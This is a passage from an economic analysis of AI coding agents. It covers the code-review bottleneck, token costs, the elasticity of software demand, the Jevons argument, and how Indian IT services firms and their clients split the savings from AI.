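Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data in another large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 developers and matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing with an earlier year avoids the common problem that many developers who appear not to use AI in a recent year are using it privately.

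The gains they found are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, but shrink at every step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted code completion, interactive agents and agents that work on their own wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

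Several things account for the difference in size. Demirer and colleagues studied individuals who chose to use the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because an agent can produce thousands that nobody needs. And the GitHub data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, where reviews and approvals are likely to be stricter. Releases are the closest of these measures to a product that someone can use, and on that measure the two studies are fairly close, with increases of 30 and 13.7 percent.

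Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is of little use without extra people to review and release it. If a stage gives both inputs equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the incoming code raises that stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

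Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 measures how well AI output replaces the human work that remains at later stages. It is not the value of *σ* in the earlier formula for cheaper AI, where employment rises whenever the elasticity of demand is larger than *σ*. A *σ* of 0.25 would leave engineers little to fear, but *σ* is much higher for an engineer whose whole task an agent can do. The estimate will also go out of date if agents take over reviewing and releasing.

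### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. In their model, AI lets engineers write more code per hour but lowers the quality of what they submit. Reviewers therefore receive more pull requests, and each one needs more correction.

According to the November figures in Woodruff's summary, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rises by 56.1 percent. Code waits 59.9 percent longer before a reviewer looks at it, and the review then takes 58.5 percent longer. Reviewers leave 38.6 percent more comments on each change.

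*Queue & AI* (2026) uses queueing theory to explain how a moderate increase in work can cause a disproportionate delay. If a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and an average of seven arrive, at random times, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average of a third of a day from arrival to approval. If nine arrive, the average is a full day, which is three times as long for 29 percent more work. If more than ten arrive, the queue keeps growing until people write less code or review it less carefully.

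Waiting for review does not cost much in wages, because the programmer can work on something else in the meantime. But it delays the product, and the programmer has to remember what the change was about when it comes back. Reviewers' time is the larger direct cost. Chen and Stratton estimate that after adopting agents, firms use 22.7 percent less labour for coding and 43.4 percent more for review, which means that much of the time saved on writing code goes into reviewing it.

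Firms cannot easily fix this by hiring reviewers. According to Woodruff's summary, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. A new hire has to learn the system first, and an experienced engineer who spends the day reviewing has less time to teach it.

A firm can also speed up review by lowering its standards. In the company that told its developers to double their output, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. AI may not be the only cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers who started working with agents. The same thing happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so something other than agents probably caused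 much of the change.

Hasty review lowers the initial cost of software but may raise later costs, because someone has to repair the faults that reviewers missed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, which suggests that those firms maintained their standards. Woodruff points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

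### Whether agents can do the rest of the work

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software development into three layers: decide, execute and deliver. People decide what to build, someone writes it, and people then make sure that it works for its users and take responsibility for it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two.

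They cite Levie's observation that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype themselves and don't see the 90 percent of the work that turns it into a product. Their account fits the evidence on output well, since it explains why a large increase in code has led to only a small increase in finished software. It also explains why experienced reviewers have become scarce.

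The weak point is the prediction that the outer layers will hold. Reviewing and testing belong largely to the last layer, and agents are already doing some of both:

- *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures according to which its Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews, ten times as many as less than a year before. More than one in five reviews on the site involve an agent.
- At the company with the doubling target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review soon after the target came in.
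- Awan found small but consistent improvements in testing among developers who worked with agents, compared with developers who did not.
- Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours' human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

AI review tools have not yet removed the bottleneck in code review. In Chen and Stratton's revised data, 79.1 percent of firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. An AI reviewer can also add work if an engineer has to read its comments as well as the code. Agents also generate much of the work that needs reviewing. Jellyfish reports that they now open nearly half of all pull requests at the companies that use AI most.

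Demirer and colleagues, who measured the bottleneck, expect improvements in AI to ease it, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. In their own paper, Demirer and colleagues say this depends on whether AI can write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages.

A good enough agent can find faults in a pull request, but taking the blame when a payment system fails is a matter of law and trust, and may stay with people however good agents become. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that every release will need a responsible human, and software could still become much cheaper. The cost depends on how many hours that person spends, so an engineer who reads every line of a change costs far more than one who reads a summary and signs.

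The cost of deciding what to build may take longer to fall. An agent can draft a specification or compare designs, but it can't settle a disagreement between a bank's fraud team, which wants more checks, and its sales team, which wants fewer. This stage cost $35,000 in the $100,000 example, so if AI made everything else free, the total would fall by 65 percent.

In the five-year simulation in Chen and Stratton's revised paper, growth in software output depends heavily on the speed of review. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. If a firm's total spending on engineers and AI stayed the same, its unit cost would fall by about 37 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second. A 77 percent fall is still well short of the 90 percent discount that the name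 of Palihapitiya's company refers to.

### What the AI itself costs

Token spending offsets part of what a firm saves on engineers' time. It is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. In 2026 the effective price was falling fast, but token use was rising faster.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so buyers save by switching to newer models. A firm can do the same work for much less if last year's capability is enough for it. Always buying the most capable model brings better results, but the price per token may not fall at all.

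If the price of a given level of capability falls 70 percent a year, a firm's bill for it shrinks only if its token use grows less than about 3.3-fold in that year. Agents make that difficult because the firm pays for the text at every step of a task, including failed attempts. Engineers can also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of Codex users managed three or more at the same time at some point each week.

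Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Programming accounts for half of the traffic that the marketplace classifies by purpose. Some of the growth came from new customers, so it overstates how much more each engineer uses. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues. These researchers are an extreme case because they use their employer's own product, but they show how far use can rise when cost is not much of an obstacle.

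Other employers noticed the cost. The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Business Insider, describes a craze for "tokenmaxxing" in May, in which company leaderboards encouraged engineers to compete over how much AI they used. By the end of the month, Uber's chief operating officer had said that the rising cost of tokens was becoming unacceptable, and Amazon had shut down its leaderboard. In June, companies turned from experimenting to controlling costs. Pardinas (2026), writing for Jellyfish, summed up the half-year as "Exploding Spend, Diverging Returns".

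The gain in output sets a limit on how much token spending can pay for itself. Suppose an engineer costs $133,080 a year, the median American developer's salary, and agents raise finished output by 13.7 percent, as in Chen and Stratton's revised estimate. If headcount and all other costs stay the same, the change in unit cost depends on the token bill:

| Token bill per engineer | Share of salary | Change in unit cost |
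|---|---|---|
| $200 a month | 1.8% | −10.5% |
| $1,000 a month | 9.0% | −4.1% |
| $2,000 a month | 18.0% | +3.8% |

The break-even point is about $1,500 a month. It would be higher if the calculation included benefits and office space, and much lower in India, where engineers earn less but tokens cost the same. An engineer who uses agents heavily may get more than the average gain, so a bill above $1,500 is not necessarily wasteful.

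The limit on token spending would also rise steeply if agents removed the review bottleneck. If output rose by 341.4 percent with the same number of engineers, a firm could spend more than three times each engineer's salary on tokens and still produce software more cheaply than before.

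## Whether buyers want enough extra software

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, expects buyers to want enough extra software to keep creating jobs for developers in the near future. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that software output per American developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster than output per developer, at about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed more developers. Their number reached 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

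Automated testing, open-source software and cloud computing all made developers more productive before AI did. Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, yet the number of developers kept growing. Bessen therefore finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent gain from AI would not create jobs too.

The first part of this case is true by definition, since the number of developers is total output divided by output per developer. The second part is a causal claim that holds only if output grew *because* software became cheaper or better, and will grow for the same reason again.

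### From revenue to real output

Statisticians measure real software output by dividing the money spent on software by a price index, because it can't be counted in physical units such as tons or yards. American businesses invested $754.8 billion in software in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Nonresidential Software, Transactions*. The price index for that year, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, was 88.0, with 2017 set at 100. Dividing by 0.880 gives about $858 billion at 2017 prices. The same calculation for 2003 gives $121 billion. Real investment therefore rose sevenfold, or 9.3 percent a year, which matches Bessen's figure.

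Real output can therefore rise while revenue stays the same. If customers spend $100 billion in each of two successive years and the price index drops from 100 to 80, real output rises by 25 percent, but sellers have no extra revenue to pay anyone with. The table shows real output and revenue separately, using the spending totals in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* for the earlier years. The last two rows combine these series with Bessen's productivity figures.

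| Average change per year | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on software | +7.4% | +7.9% |
| Price index | −1.9% | −0.4% |
| Real output | +9.5% | +8.3% |
| Real output per developer (Bessen) | +3.9% | +6.0% |
| Number of developers, implied | +5.4% | +2.2% |
| Money spent per developer, implied | +1.9% | +5.6% |

Revenue did not stall. Spending grew slightly faster after 2022 than before, although general inflation was also higher in those years.

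The rest of the table supports Bessen's argument less well. Real output grew more slowly after 2022, so output per developer grew faster only because employers added developers more slowly. Because the price index hardly moved, most of the productivity gain since 2022 is a rise in dollars spent per developer. That rise may be good for engineers, but it is weak evidence that AI made them more productive.

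The implied headcount growth of 2.2 percent a year is also hard to reconcile with Bessen's own count, which rose by 400,000 developers from a base of 2.1 million, or more than 5 percent a year. The February figure may be unusually high, or Bessen may measure output a little differently. The 2.5 million is also well above the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1.7 million for 2024, so Bessen evidently uses a broader count.

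### What past growth says about price

Between 2003 and 2025, the price of software fell by 1.7 percent a year and volume grew by 9.3 percent a year. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity of demand would be above 5, which is implausibly high, so much of the growth must have had other causes. Fleming (2024) notes in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* that at the start of the century internet use was limited, and neither the iPhone nor cloud computing in its present form existed. A shop that opened a website in 2005, for example, needed software that it would not have bought ten years earlier at any price.

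As a rough approximation:

growth in volume = elasticity × fall in price + growth from other causes

Other causes must have added about 6.8 percent a year if the elasticity was 1.5, or about 8.5 percent if it was 0.5. Both elasticities fit the data equally well, so two decades of rising output and employment are compatible with inelastic demand.

The elasticity determines whether Bessen's hypothetical 50 percent productivity gain raises or lowers employment. If engineers are the only cost, their pay stays the same and buyers receive the whole saving, the price falls by a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers take 84 percent more software and firms need 22 percent more engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take 22 percent more software and firms need 18 percent fewer engineers. In that second case, if productivity then stopped rising and other causes kept raising employment by 8.5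 percent a year, employment would return to its original level in about two and a half years. Someone who compared only the start and the end would conclude that AI had not reduced employment, even though there would have been more jobs without it.

### How good the price figures are

All of this depends on a price index that rests heavily on assumptions. For prepackaged software, Fleming explains, the Bureau of Economic Analysis starts with the prices that publishers report and subtracts 3.192 percent a year to correct for improvements those prices miss. The reported prices were higher in March 2026 than in December 2003, at 106.0 compared with 100 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*. The long fall in the measured price of packaged software therefore comes entirely from the adjustment. Because the adjustment is the same every year, it cannot capture any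 extra improvement that AI brings.

The price of custom software is also hard to measure. Its index in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* fell by only 0.6 percent between 2022 and 2024. But the bureau builds this index from packaged-software prices and developers' wages, with a correction for productivity, so a discount that a bank negotiates with its contractor would not show up directly.

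In-house software isn't sold, so the bureau adds up what it costs to produce, mainly developers' pay. If employers raise salaries, measured spending on in-house software rises too. The spending figures are therefore partly circular as evidence about pay, though in-house software was only about a seventh of the total in 2023.

Fleming thinks the official index misses most of the fall in software prices. He estimates what software costs a company's IT department, including cloud services and open-source code, and finds that prices fell 6.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0 percent in the official index. Applying his estimate to the bureau's spending totals raises volume growth from about 11 percent a year to about 17 percent, and cuts the ratio of volume growth to price decline from 5.7 to 2.6. Spending in dollars is the same under either index, so it is the safer number for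 judging how much is left to pay engineers.

### Spending up to late 2026

Spending on software has sped up since coding agents came into wide use, but not dramatically. American businesses' investment in software grew by 7.3 percent in 2023, 7.5 percent in 2024 and 8.9 percent in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, software investment including the government's ran at an annual rate of $936.4 billion, 9.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *All Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Nonresidential Software, Transactions*. Business investment in software grew faster in 2021 and 2022, at 11 to 13 percent a year, before coding agents existed.

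Software publishers did better. Their revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $169.8 billion, 13.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5112*.

Over the same year, the volume of business investment in software rose by 13.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. The bureau's price index fell by roughly 3.6 percent. Optimists predict this combination of lower prices, higher volume and higher spending. The price figures are erratic, however. The index rose in the second half of 2025, then fell at an annual rate of 11.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Private Domestic Investment*). Volume has continued to grow since, with software investment rising at an annual rate of 9.6 percent from July to September (Wiseman 2026, *US economy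 grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

Consumer software prices, however, have recently risen. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), describes a price index that had fallen by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose about 20 percent, an annual rate of 73 percent.

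Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a quarter of the increase in the index to accessories such as flash drives, whose price rose by about 70 percent as data centres bought up memory chips. Part of the rest may be a quality improvement that the index treats as a price rise, since a spreadsheet with a built-in AI model is better than one without. But sellers also have a new cost. Each question that a user puts to an AI feature takes computing power, and a company that charges a flat subscription may raise it to cover the bill. To that extent, the extra software revenue goes to computing rather than to engineers.

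Software spending is also rising worldwide, as it is in the United States. Gartner (2025), a research firm, put it at $1.24 trillion in 2025, up 11.9 percent, and forecast $1.43 trillion for 2026. By July, Gartner (2026) expected total spending on information technology to grow by 14.2 percent to $6.37 trillion, with data centres and rented computing growing fastest. The tenfold fall in software spending that Palihapitiya predicted two years earlier has not begun.

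The AI boom has given companies a new reason to buy software, much as the internet did. They may be spending more because they want AI products rather than because older products got cheaper, so the rise in spending does not show that demand is elastic.

### Cloth, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) presents a theory of when cheaper production creates jobs and when it destroys them, using two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. In all three industries, technology removed most of the labour needed for each unit, yet employment grew for decades before it fell. These industries spent more decades adding jobs than losing them, according to Bessen's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, which is based on the same history.

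Bessen attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. Cloth was once so expensive that most people owned very little of it. When machines made it cheaper, people bought many more clothes, then curtains and upholstery, and the mills hired more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes. Machines kept reducing the labour needed to make each yard, but people no longer bought much more cloth when prices fell, so jobs disappeared.

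The same logic works for software if one thinks of a company with a list of possible projects, each worth a different amount. The company carries out every project that is worth more than it costs. The numbers here are invented:

| Cost per project | Projects worth doing | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 2 | $2.0 million |
| $500,000 | 8 | $4.0 million |
| $250,000 | 25 | $6.3 million |
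| $125,000 | 50 | $6.3 million |
| $62,500 | 70 | $4.4 million |

At first, each halving of the cost more than doubles the number of projects, so spending rises. When the cost falls from $250,000 to $125,000, the number exactly doubles, which is an elasticity of 1. After that, spending falls because the company has already done most of the projects it wanted. If engineers are the only cost and their pay does not change, their employment rises and falls with spending.

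Where software stands on this curve is a matter of judgement. Rising spending suggests that it has not passed the peak, but, as with Bessen's growth figures, older kinds of software may have passed theirs while new uses keep the total rising. A company is unlikely to buy a second payroll system just because the price has fallen, but it may well want software that reads every contract it has signed, which was hardly possible a few years ago. Cloth had a limited set of uses, whereas software covers anything computers can be made to do. That is a good reason to expect software to peak later than textiles did, but not to expect that it will never peak. Bessen accepts that jobs could fall if people stopped wanting new or improved programs, or if making them no longer required human labour.

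Demand for software could also change faster than demand for cloth did. Cloth took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic demand, long enough for mill workers to retire and their children to choose other trades. If the cost of software fell tenfold within a few years, a company in the top row of the table could pass the peak in spending before it had finished hiring for the extra work.

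### Objections to the Jevons argument

Stephan Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, accepts that cheaper code means more software but denies that it means more developers. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, argues that many companies run short of ideas worth building before they run short of people to build them. He also thinks AI raises output per person faster than demand for people can grow, and mentions a freelancer who now handles six projects at once.

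The economist Robin Hanson takes a different view in *When AI Day of Reckoning?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that most firms have many software projects they would like to do but shelve them mainly because of cost. The two views are closer than they seem, because whether an idea is good depends on what it costs. A tool that would save a warehouse $40,000 is a good idea if it costs $20,000 but not if it costs $100,000.

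Schmidt's own experience supports Hanson here. Once AI made software cheap to build, he built a newsletter tool, a program for managing his coaching clients and several utilities, none of which he would have attempted before. He already had the ideas, or they came quickly once the cost fell. Part of the objection still stands, because managers have to choose between ideas, and their time does not get cheaper along with code. That would slow the growth in demand but would not set a fixed limit on it.

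Schmidt built those tools without hiring anyone, which raises a more serious objection to the Jevons argument. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake (davidsj) points out that the argument assumes the same kind of people will do the additional work. More efficient steam engines still needed miners to dig the coal, but a coding agent lets anyone competent with a spreadsheet describe, test and correct a program. Jayatillake expects millions of such people to make small tools that no engineering department would have got round to, including scripts used once and forgotten. One that he made himself took seven minutes and replaced two hours' work.

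Such software is cheap partly because it has one user, runs on that person's laptop and, unlike a commercial product, needs no sales team, manual or support desk. Jayatillake concludes that demand for software engineering will explode, while demand for engineers who build similar business applications at one company after another may fall.

Accounting offers a precedent. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that cheaper professional services will mean more professional jobs. Angelo replies that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew, and that the growth went to fewer, better-qualified accountants.

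The best answer to Jayatillake is that most of these tools take no work from engineers, because nobody would have paid an engineer to write a single-use script. Some tools will create work, when a spreadsheet expert's program becomes important to a whole department and someone has to secure it, connect it to other systems and keep it running. Schmidt himself expects companies to keep a small core of specialists for this.

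But the answer only covers software that would not otherwise exist. It fails where an employee builds something the company would have bought or commissioned, and the range of such software is growing. Jayatillake's example of work that was still safe came from Christmas 2025, when an agent translated a database program into another language but most of the tests failed. Agents have improved considerably since then. This is the strongest objection to the Jevons argument, because it means demand for software can rise without raising demand for engineers, however elastic demand for software is.

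The programmer Kent Beck raises a different problem, which is that buyers may wait if they expect software to be cheaper next year. If everyone waits, spending falls now. Economists worry about the same spiral when prices fall across a whole economy.

Beck's own reply is that trying something costs so little that people go ahead anyway. Besides, falling prices delay only the least valuable projects. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 today and will cost $70,000 in a year. If it would save the buyer $50,000 a year, waiting a year means giving up that $50,000 to get a $30,000 lower price, so it is better to buy now. If it would save only $20,000 a year, it is better to wait. In the decades before 1998, spending on packaged software soared even though its price kept falling. Waiting could still hurt engineers for a year or two if prices fell much faster than they did then.

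### Software that brings in no money

The volume of software has grown much faster than spending on it. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, releases rose by 30 percent among developers who had adopted AI tools, and code grew far more than releases. American spending on software has been growing by about 9 or 10 percent a year. These figures cover different people and periods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

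A release also isn't evidence of revenue. Schmidt's tools have no customers and only one user, and much of what developers publish on GitHub is free to use.

Official statistics don't count this kind of software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates in-house production from the pay of programmers, software developers and systems analysts. If a teacher uses an agent to make a gradebook, neither the teacher's time nor the gradebook counts as software investment. Real software output could therefore be growing faster than the official 8 or 9 percent a year without the extra growth adding to engineers' pay.

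Beck compares cheap code with publishing, which was expensive and exclusive in 1995 and then became free. People published far more writing as a result, most of it terrible and some of it revolutionary. The comparison works well for the volume of software but is less encouraging about engineers' income, because newspapers lost much of their revenue in the same years and most of the new writers earned nothing.

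### Hanson's forecast

Hanson began from a stronger claim about demand than Bessen's. He wrote that if the total cost of software fell by half, total spending should more than double. Buyers would have to buy more than four times as much software, which implies an elasticity above 2. As support, he noted that the number of American software workers had grown by about 50 percent in a decade, "probably mostly due to falling costs". The official price index fell by only 15 percent between 2015 and 2025, so falling costs could mostly explain that growth only if demand was very elastic or prices fell much further, as Fleming estimates.

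After a conversation with the programmer Bram Cohen, Hanson published a more cautious estimate. He gives about even odds that AI will help software spending grow two- to threefold over the next decade, and that AI will take 10 to 20 percent of software revenue, or $400 billion to $600 billion a year.

Hanson's revised forecast of two- to threefold growth in ten years works out to 7 to 12 percent a year. That is close to the existing trend, since American business spending on software grew 2.4-fold between 2015 and 2025, mostly before AI could write much code. If AI halved the total cost of software and demand were as elastic as Hanson first suggested, spending should grow much more. The revised forecast makes sense if the older sources of growth are fading or if costs fall by less than half. The smaller fall in costs would fit the evidence that review and other human work limit finished output.

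For every $100 that buyers spend on software now, the forecast implies they will spend $200 to $300 in ten years. After spending on AI is subtracted, $160 to $270 remains for engineers, other staff, other costs and profit. Even $160 would be an increase of 60 percent, or 4.8 percent a year before inflation.

Hanson's argument, unlike Palihapitiya's forecast, has a deadline. He expects the size of the software industry to change substantially within roughly three years of wide agreement that AI makes software much cheaper. If spending does not speed up in the next few years, he would conclude that AI cuts costs far less than its advocates hope. He does not consider another possible explanation, that costs fall a great deal but buyers want less extra software than he thinks. Telling the two explanations apart would take a better measure of prices than any statistical agency now has.

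## How software-services firms and their clients split the savings

A software-services firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when its engineers work faster, unless its clients order more work. The loss shows up in the next invoice, so these firms provide the most direct test of the argument that cheaper software lowers engineers' pay.

The industry calls the lost revenue AI deflation. India is the obvious place to look for it, because its IT industry takes in $315 billion a year and has traditionally billed by the hour. According to *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, an August 2026 Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, the ten companies in the Nifty IT share index had lost $73 billion in market value since the start of the year.

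### Who keeps a 30 percent saving

Suppose a client pays a services firm $50 an hour for a project that takes 10,000 hours. The engineers cost the firm $35 an hour, which leaves $150,000 for offices, managers, sales staff and profit. AI then cuts the project to 7,000 hours. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of the AI.

| Contract | Client pays | Engineers cost | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
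| Before AI | $500,000 | $350,000 | $150,000 |
| Hourly | $350,000 | $245,000 | $105,000 |
| Fixed price, agreed before AI | $500,000 | $245,000 | $255,000 |
| Outcome-based, targets met | $500,000 | $245,000 | $255,000 |
| Outcome-based, a fifth of the fee lost | $400,000 | $245,000 | $155,000 |
| Shared savings, split evenly | $447,500 | $245,000 | $202,500 |

On the hourly contract, the firm saves $105,000 on engineers, but the client saves $150,000 because it also stops paying the firm's mark-up on the 3,000 hours no longer needed. Price pass-through, the share of a fall in unit cost that reaches the buyer as a lower price, is therefore 143 percent. The firm could restore its original total mark-up of $150,000 by charging about $56 an hour, and the client would still pay 21 percent less than before, but a rival may offer the old hourly rate.

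The firm does even worse if it has no other work for the engineers it no longer needs. It still has to pay them, so its costs stay at $350,000, the same as the invoice, and nothing is left over. Services firms call these unbilled employees the bench.

*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a typical dispute. If three engineers can now do the work of five, the client asks why it is still paying the original price. Contracts priced per employee or per support ticket have the same weakness as hourly ones.

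A firm on a fixed-price contract keeps the whole saving until the contract comes up for renewal or the client insists on reopening it. *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026), a summary of research by the Indian broker Kotak, reports that AI reduces the hours billed on hourly contracts and increases the pressure on prices in fixed-price ones.

Under outcome-based contracts, clients pay for a result, such as a system that stays online or a process that costs less to run. The services firm keeps the saving but takes on more risk. HCLTech, one of India's largest services firms, agreed in June 2025 to manage cloud systems for the German utility E.ON. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that HCLTech receives nothing in the first year, and that later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results.

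The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software-services firm, told Reuters that payment now depends on outcomes in about 80 percent of contracts in one segment. That segment runs clients' finance, human resources and similar departments, so the figure is weak evidence of how TCS charges for writing software.

Shared-savings contracts divide the gain by an agreed formula. Cognizant signed one with Daimler Truck in February, according to people familiar with the terms. In the example, the two sides evenly split the $105,000 that the firm saves on engineers, so the client gets $52,500 and the firm has $202,500 left. If they valued the hours saved at the $50 billing rate instead, the client would get $75,000 and the firm would have $180,000 left. They also have to agree on how long the work would have taken without AI, which gets harder to estimate once nobody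 works that way.

The engineers' pay for the project falls from $350,000 to $245,000 under every contract. The contract only determines how the client and the firm's owners divide the saving. To keep all the engineers busy at their old salaries, the firm needs 43 percent more work.

Engineers are more likely to get that extra work if the client keeps the saving. Under the hourly contract, the project's price falls by 30 percent, so a price elasticity of demand of 1 brings in 43 percent more work. With shared savings, the price falls by only 10.5 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.2 to bring in the same amount. A contract that protects the firm's revenue can therefore be worse for its engineers, unless the firm spends its larger margin on winning other business.

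Some clients ask for more work at the same cost instead of a lower price, according to Dhruvaraj. A client that gets 43 percent more software for the same $500,000 pays 30 percent less per unit. This arrangement is the best one for engineers because the firm still needs all of them.

### How much of the saving reaches clients

Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients want the same work done faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. Dhruvaraj reports that some clients seek cuts of the same size mid-contract. A Gartner analyst said such renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure how much faster the work has become.

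Services firms gave large discounts long before AI. Nomura, an investment bank, estimates that firms typically took 15 to 25 percent off the price when a contract came up for renewal, and that clients save 25 to 40 percent with AI, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The difference, roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, can be attributed to AI.

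That is close to the best estimate of what AI saves. In Chen and Stratton's revised study, firms that adopted agents completed 13.7 percent more tasks, or about 12 percent less labour per task if staffing stayed the same. If services firms gain about as much, clients are getting nearly all of the saving, and may be getting more than all of it once token spending is subtracted.

Some projects save far more than the average. Cognizant said in October that it had used AI to rebuild a logistics company's transport software at a net saving of 37 percent compared with the conventional approach, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). But Cognizant chose to present this project to investors, and rebuilding a system from scratch probably suits agents better than maintaining an old one.

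Profit margins also suggest that the firms have kept little of the saving. Indian services firms earn mostly foreign currency and pay many of their engineers in rupees, so a weaker rupee should raise their margins. The rupee has weakened a lot. At Infosys, India's second-largest services firm, revenue in the September quarter was 10.7 percent higher than a year earlier in rupees but only 1.5 percent higher in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). These figures imply that a given amount of foreign currency bought about 9 percent more rupees than a year earlier.

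For a firm that spends $79 of every $100 it earns, half of it in rupees, a change of that size would add about three percentage points to the margin. Infosys's operating margin stayed at 21 percent, while TCS's fell from 25.2 percent in September 2025 (Singh 2025, *TCS Q2 reports USD 7.46B revenue*) to 24 percent a year later. Lower prices are one possible reason for the fall, but TCS also spent more on subcontractors and kept more employees without client work. Still, these margins suggest that the industry is not keeping the gains from AI.

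Clients have more bargaining power because many firms offer similar work. "It's a desperate market for the service providers," Jimit Arora of the advisory firm Everest Group told Reuters. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the services firm LTM, said rivals were competing for traditional large contracts at prices that were becoming "a bit unmanageable", according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). In this part of the software business, competition turns lower costs into lower prices, as the wage argument assumes.

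### Why large discounts make a small yearly drag

Client savings of 25 to 40 percent would reduce the industry's revenue only gradually, because most contracts last several years and a firm usually has to offer the new price only when one ends. Nomura puts the drag from AI deflation at 3 to 4 percent of revenue in the fiscal year from April 2026 to March 2027.

Suppose contracts last five years, so a fifth of them come up for renewal each year. If AI adds 15 percentage points to the discount, the firm loses 15 percent of a fifth of its revenue, or 3 percent of the total. Shorter contracts bring the loss forward:

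| Contract length | Share renewed each year | Yearly drag, 10 extra points | Yearly drag, 15 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 years | 25% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 years | 33% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

If contracts last five years and AI adds 15 points to the discount at renewal, revenue after five years is 15 percent lower than it would have been without the extra discount. Even before AI, when a fifth of contracts renewed each year at 20 percent off, a firm needed new business worth about 4 percent of revenue every year to keep revenue flat. With the discount at 35 percent, it needs about 7 percent.

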